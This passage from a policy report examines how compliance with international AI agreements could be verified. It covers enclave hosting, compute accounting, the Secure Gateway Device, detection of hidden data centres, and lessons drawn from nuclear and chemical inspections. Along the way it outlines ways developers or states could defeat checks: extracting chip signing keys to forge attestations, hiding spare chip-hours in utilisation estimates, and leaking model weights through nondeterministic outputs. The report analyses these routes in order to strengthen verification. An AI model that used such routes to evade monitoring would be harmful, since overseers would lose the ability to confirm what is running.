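One remedy is to have a neutral third party host the machine. This is technically easy because the host of an enclave needs no special powers over it. In the pilot with Anthropic, any participant or an outside company could have hosted the enclave. The 2026 design for deeper evaluations offers three hosting arrangements that divide trust differently. The market for running secret models on other people's computers is also growing. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia introduced an option that lets leading developers run protected models on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies and other businesses.

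But a neutral host has physical access to both sides' secrets, and someone could bribe or coerce it. Two rival states might prefer to keep the machine in a room that opens only when both are present. The verifier would also have to record that machine's public key and reject reports signed with any other key. Otherwise the developer could extract a key from a different chip of the same type and use it to sign a false report.

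Another remedy is to make tampering visible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware does not have to withstand every attack if inspectors can tell when someone has tampered with it, the standard nuclear inspectors apply. A good chance of discovery may deter a company with a lot to lose, but a state may accept the risk. Tamper-evident seals would have to be in place early, because someone could tamper with the machine before it arrived. Inspectors would also have to check them regularly, because DDRop's device takes only minutes to install.

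Seals protect test results better than they protect secrets. If inspectors find a broken seal, they can discard the score and repeat the test on another machine, but they cannot undo any theft of weights or test questions.

Using chips from several manufacturers involves a similar trade-off. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on different types of enclave, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This could help rival states, which may not trust each other's manufacturers. Suppose three types each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being broken. An attacker who needs matching false results from all three has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. But every enclave must hold the weights and the questions, so the chance that at least one enclave leaks rises from 10 to 27 per cent. The risks are not fully independent, because TEE.fail and DDRop each affected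 both Intel and AMD.

New hardware may help, but encrypting more of the machine is not enough. Vera Rubin encrypts all its internal connections, according to VentureBeat, but the machines that DDRop attacked also had encrypted memory. A new chip also does not protect anyone who still accepts reports from old ones. A verifier can require a minimum firmware version, but this helps only if an update can fix the fault.

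The cryptographic weaknesses reported in December 2026 are another reason to replace parts of the system. The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues uses an elliptic curve to protect the model on its way to the enclave. If someone recorded the encrypted upload and later broke the curve, they could recover the weights, even if the enclave had worked perfectly. Schnabl and colleagues note that a real system could use post-quantum methods instead. A developer would have to switch before uploading anything it wants to keep secret for years.

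Even an unbreakable enclave would not establish claim (d), because the developer could run every declared job in genuine enclaves while training a secret model on other chips. To detect this, the verifier needs evidence about all the developer's computing, for instance from devices placed outside the chips.

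## Designs for detecting undeclared computing

A proof about one training run gives no evidence about any other. A developer can support claim (d), that it carried out no other large training run, only by accounting for all its chips, including any unknown to the verifier.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, July 2025) points out that a state can show it has an AI capability by using it, but showing that it lacks one takes a great deal of evidence of different kinds. Counting something finite can make the problem manageable. If a state has a known number of chips, then the more of their time its declared work accounts for, the less is left for undeclared work. Chips suit this better than data or algorithms, which fit on a hard drive, or electricity, which has too many other uses.

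The evidence that such counting would work is mostly engineering analysis, and many of the devices exist only as designs.

### Six layers of checks

A regime that uses several of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose should survive the failure of one.

| Layer | How it would expose undeclared work | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Chips sign a log of everything they run, or stop working without a current licence | Attestation, but no proven way to stop an owner leaving jobs out of the log |
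| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Taps for ordinary networks, but not for the fastest links between AI chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, heat or electromagnetic signals | Meters, but no complete method for turning readings into a count of operations |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report a violation | Programmes in many industries |
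| Interviews | Employees contradict a false declaration | Long practice in other fields |
| Intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | National agencies |

Chip features give the most detailed view because they can record the exact code and data. But they are hard to secure against a state that controls the chips or helped to make them. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities from 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Many hardware flaws also cannot be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

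Taps and sensors avoid this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. But they observe the chips only from outside, so their results are less precise. Keeping the errors small might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. Employees need a safe way to report, though, because the developer may be watching their computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the developer to regularly send many employees to an office the verifier controls. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, nobody can tell which visitor reported something. Employees who know of no violation could still help by checking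 whether the declaration matches their own work.

Six layers that each had an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation would together detect it 88 per cent of the time, but in practice the chances are linked. A state that can run its project with a small, loyal group weakens all three personnel layers at once, and AI systems that do more of the engineering make such a group more feasible. However, defeating a technical layer also takes people, such as those who find a flaw in a chip or tamper with a sensor, and any of them might reveal the project.

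### What a site could have computed

*Compute accounting* compares the work a data centre could have done with the work its owner declared. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each able to do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, and electricity meters show all of them running for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The owner declares one training run of 10²⁵ operations.

At full speed, the run would take 2.8 million chip-hours. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and their efficiency ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work. Training commonly reaches about 50 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on the efficiency the verifier assumes:

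| Assumed efficiency | Chip-hours the declared run needs | Chip-hours left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.9 million | 0.3 million (4%) |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 1.6 million (23%) |

If the verifier assumes 40 per cent utilisation but the developer secretly reached 50, the accounts look almost balanced even though the developer had 1.6 million chip-hours to spare. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent but an honest developer only managed 40, the accounts show a large gap that the developer cannot explain. Baker and colleagues prefer the higher estimate because it leaves less room for cheating. To protect honest developers, the verifier could base the estimate on what engineers achieve in practice and help slower developers reach it.

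A gap of 1.6 million chip-hours equals about 2,300 chips running for a month, which is too little for the large runs that Baker and colleagues want to catch. But the error is a percentage, so it grows with the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same percentage error would hide 16 million chip-hours, or about 7,600 chips running for three months, which is enough for a large run.

Sensors could narrow the gap in two ways. The verifier could estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used, although the energy per operation varies with the type of work, the temperature and the chip's speed. The verifier could also compare the chips' power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. Neither method is ready, and a developer might find ways to imitate the expected pattern.

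The developer can also cheat by declaring work it never did, for instance by listing the same job twice. The verifier therefore has to check that the declared work is genuine before subtracting it, for instance by looking for duplicates and rerunning random parts of it.

### The Secure Gateway Device

A developer that trains a secret model usually wants to get it, or its answers, out of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, presented a design at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, that would record everything entering and leaving. They call it the Secure Gateway Device:

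1. Customers' requests reach the data centre encrypted, and a gateway decrypts them. The device sits just behind this gateway, before the internal network that passes requests to the servers. Answers leave by the same route.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet in which a sender could hide a message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes.
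4. The developer stores the full contents for as long as the agreement requires.

The hashes commit the developer to its traffic, so it cannot later invent a different history. The design assumes that the data centre has no other outside connection, and inspectors would have to monitor the building to ensure this.

The verifier has reason to fear that a device like this will let secret traffic through, and the developer has reason to fear that it will leak more than hashes. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each side therefore supplies some of the parts and monitors the other side's. Inspecting the chips inside would not be enough, because no known technique can give enough assurance that a complex chip contains no hidden functions.

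They do this with *passive splitters*, optical parts that send a copy of the light in one fibre down a second fibre. A splitter runs no software that anyone could hack. The developer puts one on the line to the verifier, recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else is leaving. The hashes also pass through a stage that the developer controls, which evens out their timing. The verifier has a splitter after this stage to check that the developer did not alter them.

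Some of the values the device writes into packets have to be random, and a side that chose them alone could use them to carry a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before either reveals one. They then combine the two numbers by writing a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 0110 from the developer and 1100 from the verifier give 1010. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

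### Replaying a challenged record

Suppose that each packet carries one token, each hash covers 150 packets, and two customers receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens, one after the other. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges this hash, the check works like this:

1. The developer looks up which requests the hash covers.
2. It sends both requests and answers to a protected facility, with a note of which parts belong to the hash.
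3. The facility runs the declared model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them.
4. The verifier learns whether the result matches the hash it received at the time.

A match shows that the declared model accounts for this traffic. After enough matches, the verifier can estimate how much of the chips' time the declared work took and how much was left for other work.

The groups can't be too large, because checking a hash means repeating all the work it covers, which would be a month of work if there were one hash per month. They also can't be too small. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could find out which token the customer received by hashing each of the about 200,000 tokens that a typical model can produce. Grouping at least 100 packets prevents such guessing.

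Storage is not a serious obstacle. In a worst case with 100,000 GPUs, the cluster sends out 200 million tokens a second, and a year of traffic fills about 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would need 200 petabytes to store a hash of every packet, but about 1.3 petabytes if each hash covered 150 packets.

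### What 3,200 checks can find

The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks and one false record in every thousand, this is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or 96 per cent. When the total number of records is very large, its exact size makes almost no difference to this chance.

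The same number of checks is much less likely to find a rare violation. If there are 10,000 records and only one is false, checking 3,200 different records finds it 32 per cent of the time. (The formula gives 27 per cent because it allows the verifier to pick the same record twice.) To reach 95 per cent, the verifier would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000. Even checking every record would not reveal a run that the developer never logged.

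These odds are good enough against a secret service that answers customers. One-thousandth of the output of 100,000 chips is the work of 100 chips, far less than a large violation needs. Training is harder to detect because it can run for months without sending anything out of the building. The developer could also keep the finished model inside and use it there. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device makes it hard to get the results of secret work out but does not directly prevent the work. They are working on taps that could observe training through the links inside the data centre. According to Baker and colleagues, covering all of those links would require changing some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster.

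Some hidden channels would also remain. The largest is in the model's answers, because replays have to tolerate small differences between runs, which a developer could use to carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to make the answers exactly repeatable, so that replays need no tolerance. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for this that reportedly causes little loss of speed.

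The device has not been built yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while the worst case with 100,000 GPUs would require about 320,000. The gap looks more manageable because others have built equipment that cleans network traffic at 100,000 megabits per second, and several devices could share the load. A small demonstration would take a few engineers a few months, and specialists would then have to try to defeat it.

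### A data centre that both sides control

The replay needs a facility that both sides trust with their secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a *neutral mutually verified data centre*, which the two sides would build and guard together, preferably in a country that is not closely aligned with either. Nothing would enter or leave without both parties' consent, and each might keep the right to erase or destroy the machines if someone attacked the site.

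The developer's data centres would produce commitments to their work, using either the security features of existing chips or new network devices such as the Secure Gateway Device. The developer would then send the full data to the neutral site, which would confirm that the data match the commitments, run the verifier's secret tests, and release only the results.

If an automatic test gave an unclear result, a human assessor could examine the data inside the site and send out a single yes or no for each question. But nobody can erase an assessor's memory as they can a computer's, so Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years afterwards. They add that in an extreme case assessors might have to live in isolation for years, but consider this unworkable in most situations.

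The proposal is meant to work under four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can split the training of a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

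The last two explain why so much of the design is devoted to secrecy. The first two make undeclared sites more dangerous, because a violation might need only a few small ones. The neutral data centre cannot find these sites, since it examines only the data the developer sends it. Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence agencies to limit what a state could leave out of its declaration.

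### Finding hidden sites

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The clearest sign is the cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. But running 5,000 H100s for three months would count as a large use of computing under Baker and colleagues' definition, so satellites alone might miss a serious violation.

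Another approach is an agreement to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Under such an agreement, the verifier would only have to search for chips hidden before tracking began.

There may be many undeclared sites. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Inspectors should be able to locate more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 100,000 could fill 20 hidden sites with 5,000 chips each.

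Chips could also help show where they are. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's March 2026 overview of its earlier report on verification, describes chips that exchange signed messages with servers at known places. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. But a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's signing key and use it to reply from somewhere else.

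Verifiers can also look for the people and suppliers a hidden site would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes interviews with researchers, cooling technicians and hardware sellers, as well as sting operations against people who trade in unmonitored chips. These methods can work even if the site can't be seen from above.

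*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the seabed as a place to hide a data center. It finds that power and cooling for 100,000 H100s would be manageable there, but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected faults interrupted training about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 GPUs would have an interruption about every half hour, and many common repairs must be done by hand.

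Heat sensors would probably miss a running underwater data centre unless the water was shallow and calm. Microphones might do slightly better. The best chance to detect it would be during construction, because only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar skills, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide a data centre underground or disguise it as another industrial building. This is only partly reassuring, because those sites would be easier to maintain and would not need the cable-laying ships.

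### How soon it could be ready

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today but could become verifiable within a few years if states make a serious effort. In a summary table, they assume five years. They think network devices might take only several months to design, build and install, while new chip features would take years to spread. MIRI is more optimistic about simple methods, since inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately, but warns that current chip security may not withstand a determined state.

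Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical layers. They found that most of the research problems they listed had received little or no work by early 2025. One research programme on secure monitoring hardware had received $4.1 million in 2024, far less than the serious effort the Oxford estimate assumes. The neutral data centre also faces security problems with no publicly known solution, and Harack and colleagues call its feasibility a major crux for the whole field.

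Koopmanschap and Barten think the methods for known chips are already sufficient, at least technically, because inspectors can have the power cut if they cannot tell what the chips are doing. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming that it is doing only permitted work. But few states would accept such a rule for long, because it would also stop useful work.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. A few years is plausible for monitoring declared data centres if the devices survive determined attempts to defeat them. It is much less plausible for finding every hidden site, which gets harder with time. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a dangerous model every year, a violation that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in three years, far too few for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten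 therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a verification regime. Baker and colleagues accept that no regime could hold back a given capability indefinitely, and see a regime's purpose as giving states time to prepare defences before the capability spreads.

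## The record of nuclear and chemical inspections

Nuclear inspectors have checked governments' declarations for more than half a century, and sometimes those governments were lying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does most of this work. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and the agency checks that none of it goes into a bomb. Three cases in the early 1990s tested whether such declarations were correct and complete.

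### Iraq, 1991

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went twice a year to Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre outside Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by one of the agency's chief inspectors, reports that the facilities Iraq had declared took up little more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings there, Iraq was secretly separating plutonium and testing ways to enrich uranium.

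The inspectors missed this largely because of the rules they worked under, as Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) explain in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*. They had routine access only to agreed measuring points inside declared facilities. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but in practice it needed compelling evidence first. A state also didn't have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material went in, so Iraq could build large plants before it had to report them.

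After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors far wider powers. In April 1991, Iraq declared that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons. In May, inspectors visited Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, and noticed that it had needed far more electricity than such a factory would. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project then studied photographs of the buildings. The photographs and other intelligence were evidence of calutrons, which use huge magnets to separate uranium isotopes.

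The inspectors followed a tip to a military camp where Iraq had taken the equipment, but guards kept them out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. They arrived at the next camp without warning. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Two others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. In July, Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enriching uranium.

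It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium. Thorne writes that Iraq had never reported any of this to the IAEA, but Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq had properly declared its imports from Niger and Portugal and was not required to report the location or scale of the ore concentrate it produced at home. If they are right, a declaration could satisfy the rules and still omit the raw material for a secret weapons programme.

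The Iraqi case is strong evidence that inspectors learn little about undeclared items by checking declared ones. It is much weaker evidence that inspectors can find a hidden programme, because those in Iraq had intelligence tips and were working in a country that had just lost a war and was under sanctions.

### North Korea, 1992

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration in May 1992. It said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, in only one campaign at its main plant in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left over from the process.

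Plutonium and waste from the same fuel must be consistent with each other, because the isotope mix in both depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Chemists can also estimate when the plutonium was separated, because plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and separation removes any americium already present. If 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has since decayed, the separation happened about a year ago, and if 14 per cent has decayed, about three years ago. Samples with clearly different ages cannot all come from one separation campaign.

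The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) found that the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. Hans Blix, the agency's head, compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" in a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993). There had to be more of both, but the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

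The waste was easier to look for than the plutonium. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. US satellite pictures showed two places that looked like waste stores. Agency officials had briefly visited one and seen a one-storey building containing military equipment. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden.

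North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place, saying both were military. The agency offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, but insisted that a state could not exempt a site by putting military equipment on it. In February 1993 the agency formally demanded a special inspection. In March, North Korea announced it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found the country in breach of its obligations.

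A check for correctness had thus exposed an omission, because the declared items were inconsistent with one another. But the finding did not get the inspectors into the two sites. Hiroshima for Peace quotes the agency's 2022 report, according to which the agency had not had access to any location in North Korea since April 2009.

### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa cooperated, but IAEA inspectors had to check events going back more than 15 years. When the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, it had been enriching uranium without inspections since the 1970s. To judge whether its declared stock was complete, the inspectors had to estimate how much its plants could have produced.

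The main method was a balance of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 7.1 kg of uranium-235. It produces 5 kg of highly enriched uranium containing 4.5 kg of the isotope, and 995 kg of depleted uranium. If the depleted uranium contains 0.26 per cent uranium-235, that accounts for the other 2.6 kg. But if the plant's records wrongly list it as 0.21 per cent, they account for only 2.1 kg, and half a kilogram seems to be missing, which is more than a tenth of the amount in the product.

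South Africa's records had this weakness. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an apparent discrepancy and suggests that it may have arisen because managers saw little value in depleted uranium and did not measure it carefully. The inspectors therefore compared the declared output with operating logs, shutdown periods and electricity use. Many of these records went back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required a state to keep them for only five years. South Africa withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to keep its suppliers' names secret.

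The 1992 report found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The earlier finding still held for the enriched uranium, because South Africa had melted down the weapons and returned their uranium to the declared stock ten days before inspections became compulsory. But inspectors had also visited a shed in the Kalahari Desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing there, although its concrete floor hid a shaft dug for a test that never took place. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the agency's questions about this site helped persuade the government to disclose the programme.

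Inspectors then went through many thousands of records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the discrepancy at the plant that had made the bomb material shrank to within the normal uncertainty of such data. The agency judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. The evidence on the weapons was thinner, because the government had finished destroying most of the secret documents the day before the announcement. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme.

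### What the Additional Protocol added

Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the agency had concentrated almost entirely on correctness and neglected completeness. It could fix some of this under its existing powers. In 1992, for example, it began asking for the designs of new plants much earlier. It needed new legal rights to fix the rest, and in May 1997 its board approved the *Additional Protocol*, a model agreement for states to add to their existing agreements.

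The protocol expanded what a state must declare to include uranium mines, nuclear fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make enrichment equipment, and exports of such equipment. Export reports are especially useful for checking that declarations are complete, because one state's declaration can reveal an omission in another's.

The Additional Protocol also widened inspectors' access. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) notes that inspectors can enter all buildings on a nuclear site at short notice, which would have made Iraq's activities at Tuwaitha much harder to hide. They may also ask to see other places. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that, depending on the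 type of place, inspectors may seek access to confirm that nothing undeclared is there or to resolve a question about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete. Inspectors can wipe surfaces for dust and analyse single particles, which can reveal work that ended long before.

States accepted these rights only with limits. The agency may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (Powell, 2002). The United States can exclude anything of direct national security significance, a right that states without nuclear weapons do not have. Negotiators dropped early proposals to make states report equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Germany, worried about the burden on its industry, resisted the new measures until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. The protocol is voluntary, and in March 2009 Iran,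 Brazil and Egypt were among the states with significant nuclear activities that had not adopted it.

### What a host may cover up

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further in one respect. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state, declared or not. Chemical plants and military bases contain many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the convention gives the host a right to *managed access*. The host may:

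- remove sensitive papers from offices
- shroud equipment, stores and displays, and log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the products of their decay, are present
- let the inspectors choose only some of the buildings, at random
- in exceptional cases, admit only certain members of the team to a particular area.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If it refuses full access, it has to offer another way of settling the question. The host can therefore protect a secret without ending the inquiry, which is better for the verifier than giving the host a simple right to refuse.

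Random selection can miss forbidden work, however. If two of a site's 20 buildings are used for such work and inspectors may choose five, they will miss both 55 per cent of the time. The host can also take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the site. To limit what the host can remove in that time, inspectors may watch the exits and check vehicles as they leave. The team in Iraq had to improvise its watch from a water tower.

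No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these rules would work against a state with something to hide. Routine inspections of declared plants and stockpiles have a much longer record, but inspectors have had the same difficulty confirming that declarations are complete. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients in 2013, and inspectors oversaw their removal and destruction. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin in April 2017.

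### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any inspectors. Its members negotiated a protocol from 1995 to 2001 that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk.

Companies feared revealing their production strains and methods, but commercial secrecy was only one cause of the failure. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also lists disputes over biodefence and export controls. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why biology made these disputes harder to settle. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain many valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Missile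 silos, by contrast, are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so a verifier can count them from a distance.

Managed access might have protected the companies, as it does in the chemical industry, but inspectors would have learned less about compliance than they do there. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a biological one can grow from a single vial, so even a small shrouded area could hide a violation.

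### A box that shows only yes or no

Future treaties may require states to dismantle individual warheads. Inspectors would then need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but measuring its radiation can reveal secrets of its design. One solution is an *information barrier*, a device that measures the object and displays only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and the United Kingdom and Norway later built a prototype together.

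The simplest versions check *attributes*, which might include whether the object contains plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes is suitable for weapons, and whether the amount exceeds an agreed threshold. A lump of weapons plutonium in a box would pass, even if the warhead it came from had since been given a new core. A *template* check is stricter because it compares the object with a reference warhead.

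With either kind, both sides have to trust the box. The host fears that it will secretly record the measurement, and the inspector fears that a hidden switch will turn the light green. If the inspector supplies the box, the host won't let it leave, and if the host supplies it, the inspector has little reason to trust its result.

Choosing equipment at random helps inspectors detect tampering. Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. A host that has rigged one box has a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors will use that box and miss the tampering. If it has rigged two or more, the inspectors will take at least one of them apart. The host keeps the box they used, since it may contain secrets.

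This works only if taking a box apart reveals any tampering, which is doubtful for a modern chip with billions of transistors. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier using the 6502, a 1975 processor with only a few thousand transistors. The 6502 is much easier to examine, and its makers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a future treaty.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

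In 2014, Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed avoiding the problem by never recording the secret. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* adapts the zero-knowledge proof to a physical object. A beam of fast neutrons passes through the object to detectors behind it. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. But the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead brings every total to the same number.

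Suppose there are three detectors and the agreed total is 100:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's secret preload | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Neutrons through a fake with a lighter centre | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| **Total for the fake** | **100** | **115** | **100** |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine warhead they are all 100, which the inspector knew beforehand.

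Neutrons arrive at random, so real totals would vary. An average count of 100 typically varies by about 10, the square root of 100, so a reading of 115 could easily be chance. With 100 times as many neutrons, the agreed total is 10,000 and the typical variation is 100. The fake then gives 11,500, and the excess of 1,500 is 15 times the typical variation.

The variation between measurements could itself reveal the secret. If the preload were exactly 70, only the 30 neutrons that pass through the warhead would vary, by about 5.5, and an inspector who saw many measurements could infer the 30. The host therefore has to make the preload random too, with an average of 70, so that the total varies by about 10 whatever the split between preload and warhead.

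A dishonest host could load the centre detector with 25 instead of 40, so that the fake also gives 100. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which one to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. If one set suits the fake and the other suits the reference, the inspector will swap them half the time, and the centre totals will be 85 for the reference and 115 for the fake instead of 100. If both sets suit the fake, the reference always fails. Ten rounds with fresh detectors reduce the host's chance of escaping detection to about one in a thousand.

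The design uses *bubble detectors*, which contain drops of liquid suspended in a gel. A neutron can turn a drop into a visible bubble that stays in place, so the host can add bubbles in advance and the inspector can count the total later. No electronics store the secret measurement. The host must still hide how many bubbles it added, because anyone who learned that the left detector started at 70 could subtract that from the total of 100 to get the measurement.

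The 2014 results came from computer simulations. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested the method with real neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They used cubes of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead, treating one arrangement as genuine and others as fakes. The detectors distinguished the fakes from the genuine arrangement without revealing the pattern of the cubes. This is good evidence that the principle works, but the objects contained no nuclear material and were far simpler than a warhead. The experiment also tested only neutrons that pass through an object, while the full design counts neutrons the object emits as well, to help detect a change of material.

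### Finding a genuine reference

The neutron test shows only that two objects match. Two identical fakes would pass, so the inspectors need at least one warhead that they have good reason to believe is real.

Inspectors could choose a warhead from a missile on duty, at short notice. A state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own defences, and it could not know which missile the inspectors would pick. If a tenth of the deployed warheads were fakes, a random sample of ten would include at least one fake 65 per cent of the time, and that fake would almost certainly not match the others. If all the deployed warheads were fakes, they would match, but the state would have no working warheads on its missiles.

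Inspectors under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia chose missiles in a similar way, then counted the covered warheads on each one. For the neutron test, inspectors would also need seals and constant observation to make sure the host didn't swap the chosen warhead between the missile and the test site, and they would have to keep it secure for later comparisons. Confidence in the reference warhead therefore comes from military incentives and careful custody, which the zero-knowledge protocol cannot replace.

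### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. A verifier can count them, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. Heavy electricity use was a useful clue in the nuclear inspections of both Iraq and South Africa. Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, since they are easy to recognise but may serve commercial customers and military programmes at once. As with nuclear sites, a verifier who counts declared chips learns little about hidden data centres.

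The uranium balance worked because whatever went into a plant had to come out somewhere. It does not work for a model or a dataset, because a developer can copy a file without leaving a gap in any inventory. Unlike a state that dismantles a warhead, a developer that deletes a model may still have a copy. Inspectors had the same problem with South Africa's weapon drawings, because they could not be certain that no copies remained. The final weights also offer no equivalent of North Korea's americium, since different training data can lead to the same weights. The verifier therefore needs records from the time of training, and South Africa's case suggests requiring developers to keep them for much longer than five years.

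Copying makes models easier to compare than warheads, because a verifier can compare their hashes instead of using neutrons. But the verifier still needs the right reference model, which it should take from the live service, as inspectors would take a reference warhead from a missile.

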